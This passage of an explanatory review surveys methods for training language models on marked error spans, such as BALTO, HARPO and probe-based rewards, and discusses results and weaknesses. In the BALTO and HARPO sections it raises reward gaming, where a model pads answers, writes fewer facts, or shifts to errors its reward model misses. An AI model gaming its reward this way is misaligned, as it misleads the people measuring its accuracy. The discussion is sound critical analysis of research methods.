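A sound comparison would have the original and fine-tuned models respond to new, randomly chosen prompts with the same sampling settings. Annotators would judge the sentences without knowing which model had written them. Each model would have to write about 600 sentences to give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 20% to 14%. Adding a third version, fine-tuned only on correct sentences, would show whether the error labels contributed anything. The researchers would also need to check that the sentences had not become shorter or less informative.

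### Using the marked words

Mixed training gives the model one label per sentence, even though TGEA 2.0 records which words are wrong. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024) used human annotations of error spans to fine-tune translation models. Their method lowers the probability of each error span as a whole, so the model can learn which words inside it to avoid. It trains normally on the words before an error and ignores the words after it, because those may make sense only as a continuation of the mistake. On the same data, this method did better than fine-tuning on good translations alone.

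Spans also address a weakness of preference training, which makes a preferred response more probable and a rejected one less probable. *Mask-DPO* (2025) points out that this also lowers the probability of the correct sentences in the rejected response, and uses sentence-level labels to avoid this.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) turned marked spans into preference pairs. Annotators highlighted passages they disliked in 277 responses by Llama 3.1 8B and gave reasons, such as a false statement, wordiness or lack of depth. The model then rewrote the highlighted passages one at a time, and each new version was paired with the previous one and labeled as preferred. The table shows Elo ratings from 263 human comparisons of the resulting models.

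| Training data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| Final rewrites, as examples to imitate | 1377 |
| Ordinary preferences between two responses | 1465 |
| Original and final rewrite, as a pair | 1612 |
| Each rewriting step, as a pair | 1634 |

Imitating the improved responses didn't help, much as training on corrected sentences didn't improve pairwise comparison in TGEA 2.0. The model improved when training contrasted the worse version with the better one. A model trained on stepwise pairs would win about 73% of comparisons against one trained on ordinary preferences. This advantage is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4 to 247 points, and the gain from the intermediate steps is not statistically significant.

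The annotators' agreement on exact spans was negligible. Their labels would therefore be useless as gold labels for span location, but a training pair only requires a reasonable complaint and a rewrite that addresses it. The annotation added only 9% to the time annotators needed to state a preference. DPO, the most common training loss for preferences, sometimes made the model break down completely when the two versions in a pair were nearly identical.

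### Rewards for single words

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a prompt, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more probable. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2024) gave each word a reward based on the severity of any error an automatic detector found there. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to answers that must agree with supplied documents.

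They first found that only 2.8% of the tokens in Qwen3-8B's answers to financial questions were unsupported. Yet 95% of the groups of eight answers to the same question included at least one answer with an error. Penalizing a whole answer would therefore mostly penalize correct words.

In BALTO, another language model checks each factual claim and marks the fewest words that make it false. Each wrong token gets a reward of −1, and the supported factual tokens share an equal positive total. If an answer has three wrong tokens and 60 supported ones, each supported token gets +0.05. Without this balance, the model could learn to write fewer facts or to pad its answers with safe ones.

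The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. Faithfulness is the percentage of responses without hallucinations, and informativeness measures how much information the responses keep compared with the original model's.

| Training | RAGTruth, faithful | RAGTruth, informative | Financial questions, faithful | Financial questions, informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 | reference | 34.6 | reference |
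| Reward for a fully faithful response | 89.8 | 55.6 | 90.2 | 39.1 |
| Reward for the share of correct claims | 92.0 | 73.8 | 91.7 | 51.1 |
| BALTO | 98.4 | 71.1 | 92.5 | 57.9 |

All three methods made responses much more faithful but less informative. Li and colleagues multiply faithfulness by informativeness to get a single score, on which BALTO beats the other training methods. But training lowered the score of the smaller Qwen3-4B from 62.2 to 53.3 on RAGTruth and from 57.1 to 37.3 on the financial questions.

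The combined score on the financial questions fell from 53.6 to 38.6 when the penalty covered whole claims instead of only the wrong words. It fell from 53.6 to 48.7 when the researchers hid 20% of the wrong tokens from the training, and to 33.2 when they mislabelled 20% of the supported tokens as wrong. The mislabelling affected far more tokens than the hiding, so these two results don't fairly compare missed errors with false alarms. False alarms are still a concern, because a human check found that 19% of the claims the evaluator had judged false were not false.

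### Fewer errors, worse writing

In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on the human span labels in RAGTruth, then used it to train generators. A response gets a reward of 1 if the reward model marks no errors in it, and otherwise loses points in proportion to the share of its text that is marked. The full method also rewards good writing, but only in responses where the reward model finds no errors. The table gives percentages for Qwen3-4B.

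| Training | Summaries with an error | Creative writing score | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34 | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Reward for avoiding errors only | 0.72 | 9.74 | 5.29 |
| Reward for writing only | 24.31 | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Average of both rewards | 3.73 | 28.83 | 5.63 |
| HARPO | 1.08 | 27.54 | 12.35 |

Rewarding only the absence of errors cut errors by 90%, but it roughly halved the other two scores and made the responses shorter. The full method avoided these losses. But the reward model used in training also counted the errors in the final test, and it had caught only 61% of the faulty summaries in RAGTruth. The generator could have lowered its measured error rate partly by shifting to errors that the reward model misses. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that using the same model for training and testing is a problem. They did not train a generator on whole-response labels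 alone, so their results don't show how much the span labels helped.

### Repairing errors and making fewer of them

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) measured error repair and error avoidance separately. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of Gemma 3 12B to locate doubtful claims. The model then had to keep, withdraw or correct each marked claim, and other probes rewarded good repairs. The training labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search.

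The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Inserting the repairs while the model was still writing made the rest of the text more accurate, which accounted for 35 points. The repairs themselves accounted for 13, and the model making fewer errors accounted for only 10. This shows that a model can become much better at dealing with marked errors while still making most of the errors it made before. It doesn't prove that avoiding errors is harder to teach than repairing them, because the training rewarded repairs and the drop in new errors was a by-product.

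The side effects were small. The trained model made about as many factual claims per response as before when it wrote without inserted repairs (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not simply become more cautious. Its results on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In rare cases, inserting repeated or severe repairs into a response caused the rest of the text to break down.
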